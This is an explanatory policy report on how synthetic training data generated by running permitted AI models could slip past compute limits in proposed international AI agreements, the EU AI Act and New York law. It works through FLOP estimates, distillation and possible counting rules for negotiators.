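# Generating AI training data inside permitted inference: what an international agreement could count, detect and track

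## How inference produces training data, and why an agreement might miss it

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written. A developer runs an existing model, collects its outputs, throws away the poor ones and trains another model on the rest. Developers usually do this because good text is scarce. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the internet still holds about thirty times as much unused text as OpenAI needed to pre-train GPT-4, but too little of it is high quality.

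Some proposed international agreements would restrict making new AI models but let people keep using existing ones. None is yet in force. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments might confirm that known data centres are not carrying out a large training run. But the machines that answer customers can also generate training data, and rules that apply only to training might not cover that work.

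Training is computation that changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Large language models usually go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict enormous quantities of text, and then post-training, which refines them for use. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. Chatbots use inference for every reply, and AI agents use it for every step they take on a user's behalf.

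### From one answer to another model's weights

Suppose someone asks a model how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The server splits the question into tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It passes them through the model's weights in a long series of matrix multiplications, which produce a probability for every token that might come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the multiplications for the token after that. Many current models write out their working, which researchers call a reasoning trace, before they answer. Here the model might add 333 multiples of 3 to 199 multiples of 5, subtract the 66 numbers counted twice to get 466, and subtract that from 999 to get 533. The server then sends the text to whoever asked.

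Up to this point, inference is the same for a schoolchild doing homework and a developer running a data pipeline, but the developer keeps the text. A script compares the final answer with a known solution and deletes the attempt if the two disagree. Ord describes the same procedure for proofs and computer programs, which reasoning models generate in bulk. The developer tests them and adds the best to the next model's pre-training data. Essays have no answer key, but a developer could still have a model draft many, edit them intensively, rate them for originality and accuracy, and keep the top few. The selection ratio is the number of outputs generated for each one kept.

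Months later, perhaps in another country, a training program loads the file. It feeds a new model the question and the opening of the trace, and measures the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have raised that probability, and makes those changes. After many such texts, the new model tends to produce the same sort of working unaided, though how much it improves depends on the quality of the data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The teacher's weights stay the same throughout, and only the last stage, on the student's machines, is training.

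### Fixed models and models in training

The teacher model in that example was fixed. Its owner could register its weights and code with inspectors once, making it a declared model, and then run it for a year. Every output would come from the registered weights.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model generates the data for its own training. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and each attempt is called a rollout. Software scores the rollout, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer then copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model. This can be a large part of development. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training.

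Rollouts are easier for an agreement to cover and detect than data from a fixed, permitted model. They are part of a process that changes weights, so a ban on training covers them on any natural reading, even if the machines that generate them are in a different building from the machines that compute the updates. An inspector could also find signs of them, because new weights have to keep arriving at the generating machines and the outputs gradually stop matching the model that the developer declared. Data from a fixed, permitted model is not part of such a process and leaves neither sign. Nothing changes on the serving machines, and the outputs come from a model that its owner is allowed to run.

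Some methods alternate between generating data from a fixed model and training a new one. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that ran its neural network thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict directly the moves that the network and search had chosen together, and the improved network played the next 25,000 games. Ord calculates that the program went through about 1,160 such rounds. He thinks a similar loop might work for language models, but is unsure how far it would go before it stalled. Under an agreement, a developer could generate the first round's data with a declared model, but would need a training run before starting the second round. An effective limit on training would stop the loop there, although the developer would still have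 the first round's data.

### What generation and training cost

The unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A parameter is, for this purpose, a weight, and each one takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through. "Active" matters because many models route each token through only a fraction of their weights. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter: 2 for the same forward pass, and roughly 4 more for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. So:

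- generation compute ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens generated
- training compute ≈ 6 × student's active parameters × tokens trained on

Both formulas leave out the attention calculations that relate each token to the ones before it. These grow with the length of the text, so a long reasoning trace takes somewhat more compute than the formulas imply.

Two examples give a sense of scale. In both, the developer keeps everything that the teacher writes and the student trains on it once.

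| | Small corpus | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Teacher's active parameters | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Generation compute | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Student's active parameters | 32 billion | 100 billion |
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Generation as a share of both | 29% | 12% |
| Selection ratio at which generation costs as much as training | 2.4 | 7.5 |

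A developer might use something like the small corpus in post-training. It would hold two million examples if each question, with its trace and answer, ran to 5,000 tokens. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a tenth of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a hundred chips could generate the corpus in a day. The large corpus is big enough to pre-train a model from scratch. At the same speed per chip, ten thousand chips would need a little over nine days to generate it.

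Generation takes less compute than training in both examples, but they assume that the developer keeps every output. A developer who keeps one output in ten must generate 100 trillion tokens to end up with the large corpus. That takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the student's training. Whether the student crosses a regulatory threshold can then depend on whether the regulator counts generation. The student's training alone stays under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, but training and generation together come to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

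The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, except that one model both generates the data and trains on it. If the developer trains the model once on each rollout it keeps, generation uses more compute than training when it generates more than three rollouts for each one kept.

### Why the hardware does the same work either way

These formulas do not depend on where the text goes. A chip multiplies the same matrices whether the output is for a customer or a training file, and other software then routes the output to either or both. A provider that keeps logs can answer a customer today and turn the log into training data next year. Ord separates inference at deployment from inference during training. This distinction is useful for planning a computing budget but difficult to enforce, because nobody may yet have decided what the output is for when it is generated.

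An agreement that allowed only inference chips might make training slower and more expensive, but those chips would be very well suited to writing a synthetic corpus. Google's newest generation of AI processors already comes in two versions, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*).

Methods that inspectors might use to rule out training have a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart regard bandwidth limits as especially promising. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves, but their connection to the outside would be too narrow for the gradients (the calculated weight changes) that distributed training requires machines to share. It would still be wide enough for the text of ordinary inference, and therefore for synthetic data, which is also text. Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which a data centre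 keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. The data centre would accurately record the hours spent generating a corpus as inference, so they would not appear among the unexplained hours.

These gaps follow from Scher and Thiergart's choice to target large pre-training runs. They say that later agreements may have to deal with inference or post-training. They also expect that it would be hard to identify a chip's workload from power consumption and similar outside measurements if a state were trying to disguise it. Telling two uses of inference apart should be harder than telling inference from training, since the operations on the chip are the same. Any evidence of a difference would have to come from outside those operations, such as from the timing or content of requests.

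### The large corpus beside ordinary traffic

By Pichai's figures, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024, about the size of the large corpus of ten trillion tokens. The monthly total reached roughly 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. At the 2026 rate, Google processes the equivalent of the large corpus in about two hours and twenty minutes, or 0.3% of a month, and the equivalent of the small corpus in about eight seconds.

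More recent figures cover only Google's APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models. The APIs handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). By late October they were handling nearly 32 billion a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, they would process about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, and ten trillion in a little over five hours.

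The comparison is rough because Google's count of tokens "processed" includes the prompts and documents its models read as well as the text they write. If only a tenth of May's total was output, the large corpus would equal 3% of the month's output, or nearly a full day's. The corpus may also take up a larger share of Google's computing than of its tokens, because some tokens, such as those in short search summaries, may come from models much smaller than the 40-billion-parameter teacher. Even after generous corrections for both, the corpus remains a small part of Google's total.

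A single job of that size would not be unusual, either. Pichai said that the top companies each process about a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, one company takes about ten days to process as many tokens as the large corpus contains. Google's internal tools for software developers went from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, enough to match the corpus in just over three days. Pichai said that this use created a feedback loop that helped improve Gemini 3.5, but that does not necessarily mean Google trained the model on the outputs.

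China's reported volumes are larger still, passing 500 trillion tokens a day by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The large corpus equals about half an hour of that use. The Chinese business site Huxiu urges caution about such totals. Its *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026) puts ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at about 180 trillion tokens a day and Google at about 107 trillion on a broad count, but broad and narrow counts for the same company can differ almost fourfold. A gap that large is thousands of times the daily output needed to write the large corpus over a year. Before inspectors could hope to notice the corpus in a provider's totals, every party would have to count tokens in the same way.

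Negotiators could respond in four ways. They could limit only training and leave data generation unrestricted, since data adds nothing to a model until someone trains on it. They could count the compute used to generate the data, including discarded attempts, towards the total for the model trained on it. A stricter agreement could permit only inference that a verifier can check, for instance by recomputing a sample of recorded requests on the declared model. Or negotiators could stop distinguishing between kinds of inference, and either limit total computing capacity or judge each finished model by what it can do.

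## First position: limit only the training step

The simplest of the four responses is to restrict training and let developers generate as much data as they like. Even ten trillion tokens of data add to what AI can do only when somebody trains a model on them, which takes chips and time. If inspectors can reliably stop forbidden training, they have little reason to care how much data developers have generated beforehand.

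The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

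Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They add that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. To learn whether an answer was going into a training file, an inspector would need to know who asked for it and what happened to it afterwards. The inspector would have to find this out in data centres full of private conversations and company documents. Even the large corpus is a tiny part of a big provider's traffic, so searching for it would disrupt much ordinary service.

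Training also has an agreed unit, the FLOP, and regulators increasingly use limits on training compute to identify models of potential concern, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, whereas computing operations are "relatively easy to define and measure". In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues favour compute limits for similar reasons, and because regulators can apply them before dangerous capabilities appear. Even Ord, who describes the synthetic data pipeline in detail, calls it "not so interesting from an AI governance perspective" on its own in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

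At present, though, regulators mostly have to take developers' figures on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds no independent technical means of checking reported training compute. Nor can regulators confirm that developers have not used distillation or fine-tuning to get round a threshold. The MIRI draft proposes using on-site inspectors and monitored data centres to check training compute. Whether it would also let regulators detect distillation or fine-tuning used to avoid a threshold depends on what it counts.

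### What the draft counts

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other search and learning methods. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. A server running a fixed model does not optimise its parameters, so its operations do not count as training, regardless of how the text it generates is later used.

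Rollouts in reinforcement learning arguably count, although Article II does not say so explicitly. Suppose a developer has a model attempt a million programming tasks and trains it on the successful attempts. The attempts probably count if the developer updates the weights along the way, but only the training counts if the developer collects every attempt from the fixed model and starts training a week later. A developer close to a limit would therefore have good reason to delay training until all the attempts were collected.

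The draft sets three limits:

- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- It requires advance reporting and approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. Smaller runs need neither.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the ban's threshold lower to allow for improvements in algorithms.

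Under Article IV, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical body can ask for more documents, refuse the run if it cannot see enough of the data, and pause the run later if the model's behaviour is worrying. So a developer could generate a corpus freely but would have to show it to inspectors before using it at this scale. The inspectors would not necessarily know where the text came from.

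Monitored runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, which the draft calls a whitelist. Article II includes "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, so the technical body could presumably refuse a run whose data came from an unapproved method. But the same definition excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Generating a corpus from a fixed model is largely prompting, so a developer could argue that the whitelist does not apply, and negotiators would need to settle the point. Even if the whitelist does cover data generation, it matters only when someone proposes a training run above 10²² FLOP, so generating the data would not itself break the agreement.

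### The two examples under the draft

The large student's training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit, so the draft bans it outright. The position is strongest in this case, because the developer cannot lawfully pre-train that model anywhere in the coalition, even if it has ten trillion tokens ready.

The developer could still use the corpus to train a smaller model. Training a student with 16 billion active parameters on all ten trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban threshold. Inspectors would see the data and might refuse to approve the training. If they approved it, and the developer had kept one output in ten, generating the data would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than eight times as much as the training, and none of that generation compute would count towards the limit.

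Scher and Thiergart warned that inference to create high-quality synthetic data might come to account for most of the compute used in training, with weight updates only a small fraction. They were discussing bandwidth limits, but a FLOP limit that counts only the training run has the same weakness.

The small student's training takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the amount that triggers monitoring, so the developer need not report the run, show anyone the data or keep to approved techniques. The run also doesn't need a monitored data centre, because the draft lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside the monitoring system. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP of training. At that rate, it would train the small student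 in about 1.4 days. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Even at half the rate they calculate, the run would take less than three days.

The same 16 chips could write the small corpus first. At 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, the speed assumed earlier for inference, this would take a little under six days, so the whole job would take about a week. If the developer kept only one output in ten, generation would take about two months on 16 chips, but a hundred chips in a monitored data centre could do it in a little over nine days, all of it permitted inference. Unlimited generation therefore helps most when a developer wants to discard most of what the teacher writes.

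### Does a small run mean a weak model?

Defenders of the position can reply that the student matters little because it is small and learns from a teacher that the agreement already allows people to use. If the student is only a cheaper copy, it adds little to what the world already has. Scher and colleagues support part of this argument, saying that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, although they think regulators would need to keep watching.

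But a small training run can still produce a large model. The draft's limit on post-training covers only new computation, so a developer can start from a model trained before the agreement without counting its earlier training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with openly released weights. If a developer took one with 100 billion active parameters and trained it once on the small corpus, the run would use 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, still too little to require reporting. It would take 4.4 days on the 16 chips, if the model fit in their memory.

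The developer might also be able to do this repeatedly. Scher and colleagues generally describe their limit as one on total training FLOP, but Article IV applies it to each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Al Ramiah and colleagues see a similar weakness in limits built into individual chips, since a developer could split a large run into many smaller ones. They think inspectors would need to link computing records across separate systems to catch this.

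The claim that a student model cannot surpass its teacher is also uncertain, and is most plausible when the student imitates the teacher's typical answers. A developer who checks the answers and deletes the wrong ones trains the student only on the teacher's better work, and could combine work from several teachers. It would take experiments to find out whether students trained this way surpass their teachers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as a loophole in laws based on training compute, along with fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model and using more inference.

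A student model that never surpasses its teacher can still be dangerous if the teacher is. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to contribute substantially to building superintelligence. Models have improved a good deal since. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone or automate much of AI development. The case for regulating only training is therefore stronger the earlier an agreement takes effect.

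### Lower limits and a ban on research

The draft provides two responses if small training runs start to produce dangerous models. The coalition's technical body can test models from declared runs, and its director can immediately lower the FLOP limits for thirty days. A longer change needs the approval of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. However, the small student model would come from an undeclared run, so the technical body might never get to test it.

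Lowering the limit enough to cover the small student would mean cutting the monitoring threshold more than fivefold. The new limit would not be easy to enforce, because the draft partly relies on small clusters being slow. 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For the small student's training to take two years, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to have about a thirtieth of the computing power of one H100.

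Inspectors already struggle to find clusters much larger than 100 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that detection gets sharply worse below about 10,000, even if nobody is trying to hide the chips. A hundred would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

The draft also responds by restricting research. Article VIII covers work that would significantly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train them. It also covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Research on how to get more capability from each generated token could well fall under these rules. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions because, by an estimate they cite, the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. They worry particularly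 about a breakthrough that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, since it might come with little warning.

Article VIII would probably do less to limit methods that developers already know. Generating answers, checking them and fine-tuning on the best is an established procedure, and a developer could do more of it without new research. The article might keep the procedure from improving, but the current version is enough to train the small student model.

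### How other proposals compare

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set limits on training compute: the MIRI draft, the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The other four focus on verification and do not specify numerical limits. The table applies the four sets of limits to the large student.

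| Proposal | Bans training above (FLOP) | Licenses or monitors training above (FLOP) | Large student (6 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | Below the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Below both limits |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Depends on the teacher's compute |

The MIRI draft blocks training of the large student model because its compute limit is unusually low. A treaty that used the same definition of training but set the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would let the developer pre-train a 100-billion-parameter model entirely on generated text.

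None of Koopmanschap and Barten's policy categories deals with generated data. For monitored data centres, they list measures such as resident inspectors, cameras, bandwidth limits and rerunning declared workloads. These are meant to stop prohibited work, but an agreement that limits only training does not prohibit generating data, so a data centre could do it for a year and remain in full compliance.

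Some of the proposals contain details that could help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set no threshold in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but they want inspectors to be able to verify that a model's outputs "were generated as claimed". Inspectors could use the same methods to enforce a rule about generated data. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, regardless of the FLOP involved. That requirement might cover the small student if it began as an existing model.

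Al Ramiah and colleagues describe secure processors that would issue receipts for each stage of a computation, so that an inspector could add up all the operations behind a set of weights. Their examples of data that would come with a receipt are activations (a network's intermediate values), gradients and pieces of the weights, but not text from another model. Aguirre explicitly covers such text in *Keep the Future Human*, where a distilled model's training compute includes the training of the larger model that supplied its synthetic data, and a fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to prepare the data.

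## Second position: count the compute that generated the data

Aguirre's rule is a broad version of a second position, that a model's compute total should include computing done before its training began. Most versions are narrower and add only the compute used to generate the data, including discarded outputs, not the compute used to train the teacher model. Developers could still generate as much data as they liked, but they would have to add the compute used to generate it to the total for any model trained on it.

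### Why developers would move work into generation

Leaving data generation out of the compute count used to make little difference. According to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and AI policy writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers can now use compute in more ways. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of one model, o1, to generate training data for a later one, o3.

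A limit on training compute alone would encourage developers to spend more compute on generating data. Training the student with 16 billion active parameters takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's ban. Its developer cannot add many parameters or tokens without crossing the limit, but could generate a hundred outputs for each one kept instead of ten. That would raise the generation compute from 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the declared total. The extra compute would probably improve the data, up to a point. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can improve a model's performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. That finding concerns the teacher's answers, and a student trained on them may not absorb all of the improvement.

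In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (it shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper), Erben, Negele and colleagues argue that any definition of training compute gives developers a reason to build systems that comply on paper but defeat the rule's purpose.

### When counting changes the result

Suppose a developer generates k tokens for each one it keeps, and trains the student on the kept data once. Dividing the earlier formula for generation compute by the one for training compute then gives:

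- generation ÷ training ≈ (k ÷ 3) × (teacher's active parameters ÷ student's active parameters)

The ratio does not depend on the size of the corpus, because the number of tokens kept cancels out. Heavier selection or a bigger teacher raises it, and a bigger student lowers it. Training on the kept data four times divides the ratio by four.

The table applies this to the students already described. The teacher has 40 billion active parameters in every row, and each student trains on the kept data once.

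| Student's active parameters | Tokens kept | Outputs generated per one kept | Generation (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Total ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 10 billion | 1 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |
| 32 billion | 10 billion | 10 | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 5.2 |
| 32 billion | 10 billion | 100 | 8 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²² | 43 |
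| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 8 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 10 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| 16 billion | 10 trillion | 1 | 8 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |

Counting the compute that generated the data makes the most difference for the small student model. A developer can generate ten outputs for each one kept and stay just under 10²² FLOP, the threshold where monitoring starts in the MIRI draft. If the developer generates a hundred for each one kept, the total is eight times that threshold.

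For the large student, counting generation adds only about 13% to the training compute if the developer keeps every output, and the MIRI draft would ban that training run anyway. But counting would stop the 16-billion-parameter student by putting it over 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the developer discarded no outputs. To stay under that limit with the same teacher and student, the developer would have to cut the corpus from ten trillion tokens to about 5.7 trillion.

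In reinforcement learning, where the same model generates the data and trains on it, the ratio is k ÷ 3, so generation is a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every rollout. Search can push the share much higher. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each of AlphaGo Zero's self-play moves took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on it took 10¹¹. Generation therefore took about 540 times as much compute as training, and a limit on the training step would have covered less than 0.2% of the total.

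Few language models have come near that. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training. Epoch AI considers even this an extreme case because phi-4 was trained on an unusually large share of synthetic data.

The formula leaves out the compute used to check outputs. Comparing an answer with a known solution takes almost no compute, but many developers have another model grade the outputs. A grader as big as the teacher uses about as much compute to read an output as the teacher used to write it. In the small example with ten outputs generated for each one kept, such a grader would raise the total from 9.9 × 10²¹ to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the monitoring line. Epoch AI describes other work that is hard to classify. For instance, the developer of Kimi K2 had models create whole practice environments,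 including tools, tasks and scoring rules. Negotiators would have to decide which of these activities to count.

### What existing rules count

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They explain how to calculate the compute that counts toward the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold may still train but takes on extra duties, such as evaluating and securing the model and reporting serious incidents.

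One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The Commission applies this to any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. Developers should count every forward pass used to generate it, including those for outputs they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to get those 10.

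Under the Commission's approach, a developer who starts from an existing model should also include the compute that trained it in the total. This would close the MIRI draft's gap for models trained before the agreement.

But the Commission lets developers leave out several kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data
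- training the teacher
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score rollouts
- experiments in generating data that fail and whose results the developer discards.

The exemption for failed experiments can conflict with the rule on discarded samples. A developer might try ten slightly different prompts, generate a full corpus with each and train on the best one. The developer could call this one batch with a selection ratio of ten, or one success and nine failed experiments. The declared generation compute would be ten times higher in the first case.

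The Commission also lets developers estimate compute by any method, provided they judge the result to be accurate within 30%. In the large example with no discarded outputs, a developer could leave out the generation compute and still be within that margin. For the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only compute that contributed directly to changes in the weights, so generation is excluded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

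New York's legislators first tried to regulate distillation directly. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order* (2026). The definition included training a smaller model on a larger one's output, so it applied to synthetic text.

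This approach relied on a model's ancestry instead of adding generation compute to its total, but the cost condition would have excluded small students. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that rate, the small student would cost less than $60,000 even if the developer generated a hundred outputs for each one it kept. The large student would cost just under $5 million if the developer kept every output.

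On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amended version that removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators took this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026.

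Rollouts should count in both states as part of reinforcement learning. Data from a separate, fixed teacher probably does not count, because the definition does not mention data generation. A regulator might still argue that generating a corpus was part of the original training run. An agreement that copied this definition would leave most of the gap open.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, industry guidance that several leading AI companies support, does not settle the matter either, because it has no rule for synthetic data. It recommends leaving abandoned versions of a model out of the count because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The final model does depend on which outputs the developer discarded, since it learns something different from a corpus without the wrong answers than from one that includes them. A developer might still give the same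 reason for leaving discarded outputs out of the count.

Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its training compute figures, which researchers often use to compare models. If negotiators based a threshold on such figures but also counted generation toward it, the limit would be stricter than they intended for models that depend heavily on synthetic data. They would have to either accept this or set a higher threshold.

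### Whether generated data is just another dataset

Erben and colleagues advised against counting most of the compute used to generate data. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play meets the second condition, because the current network generated the games and they would have been much less useful for training a different one. A corpus generated by a fixed teacher model meets neither condition. A developer can generate it at any time, store it and train several models on it, so Erben and colleagues compare it to a human-written dataset. They acknowledge that their approach conflicts with the Act, which explicitly mentions synthetic data generation.

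Their approach suits their purpose of identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, since missing some of the compute may seldom change which models those are. For an agreement meant to hold back capabilities, however, these are poor reasons for leaving out the compute that generated the data, because generating data beforehand and storing it is exactly how a developer can get round a limit on training.

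Their test also depends on details that developers control. They would count a teacher model's compute if it supplies "soft labels", the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, but not if it supplies finished text, and a developer could switch from one to the other. When a model is trained to prefer its better-rated answers, they treat those answers as reusable data, even if the model itself wrote them. So a developer could keep much of the compute out of the count by collecting every answer before training starts, as under the MIRI draft.

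### One corpus and many models

A single corpus can train many students, so an agreement would have to specify which students' totals include the compute that generated it. Suppose a developer builds the large corpus by generating ten outputs for each one kept, then trains ten students with 16 billion active parameters on it. The chips perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP altogether. Adding the full generation compute to every student would bring each total to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and their sum to 9 × 10²⁵, five times the compute the chips actually performed.

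Double counting is a problem only if someone adds the models' totals together. A limit on individual models applies to the compute that went into each one, and regulators already accept counting the same pre-training compute for more than one model. Under New York's definition, the totals for ten fine-tuned versions of one base model would each include all of the base model's original training compute. Double counting would matter more under a national compute budget, which should count each operation once.

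Dividing the compute that generated the data equally among the students has two problems, although it looks fairer. Each of the ten would have a total of about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the developer could lower every total by training more models on the same data. Regulators also could not calculate the first student's share until they knew how many others would follow.

Deciding how far back to count is also hard. Suppose a developer trains one model on the small corpus after discarding 99 outputs in every 100. At 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, this model needs monitoring. The developer then has it write ten billion new tokens, keeps them all and trains a second 32-billion-parameter model on them. Inspectors would have seen the first model, but the second model's total is only 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, well under the monitoring line, even though it benefits indirectly from all the earlier selection.

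Aguirre's rule would catch the second model, because it counts the compute used to train the teacher. But if a teacher took as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, every student's count would start at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the MIRI draft. The agreement would in effect prohibit distillation from any such model, even for modest students that add little to what people can already do. The Commission avoids this by exempting the teacher's training, but that lets a developer restart the count with each generation of models.

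### Bought, public and older data

A developer who buys a corpus may not know how the seller produced it. The Commission's rule covers private synthetic data no matter who generated it, so the buyer would need the seller's figures, including the number of discarded outputs. Sometimes the seller doesn't have them either. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers have not disclosed how much compute they use. They also worry that a rule could treat companies that buy data differently from companies that make it.

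Negotiators could require sellers to provide the figures and set a high default compute estimate for data without them. If the default assumed a 40-billion-parameter teacher and a hundred outputs for each one kept, a buyer would add 8 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 8 × 10²² for the small corpus. This would give buyers good reason to ask for records. The default would not help if a seller passed the text off as human writing.

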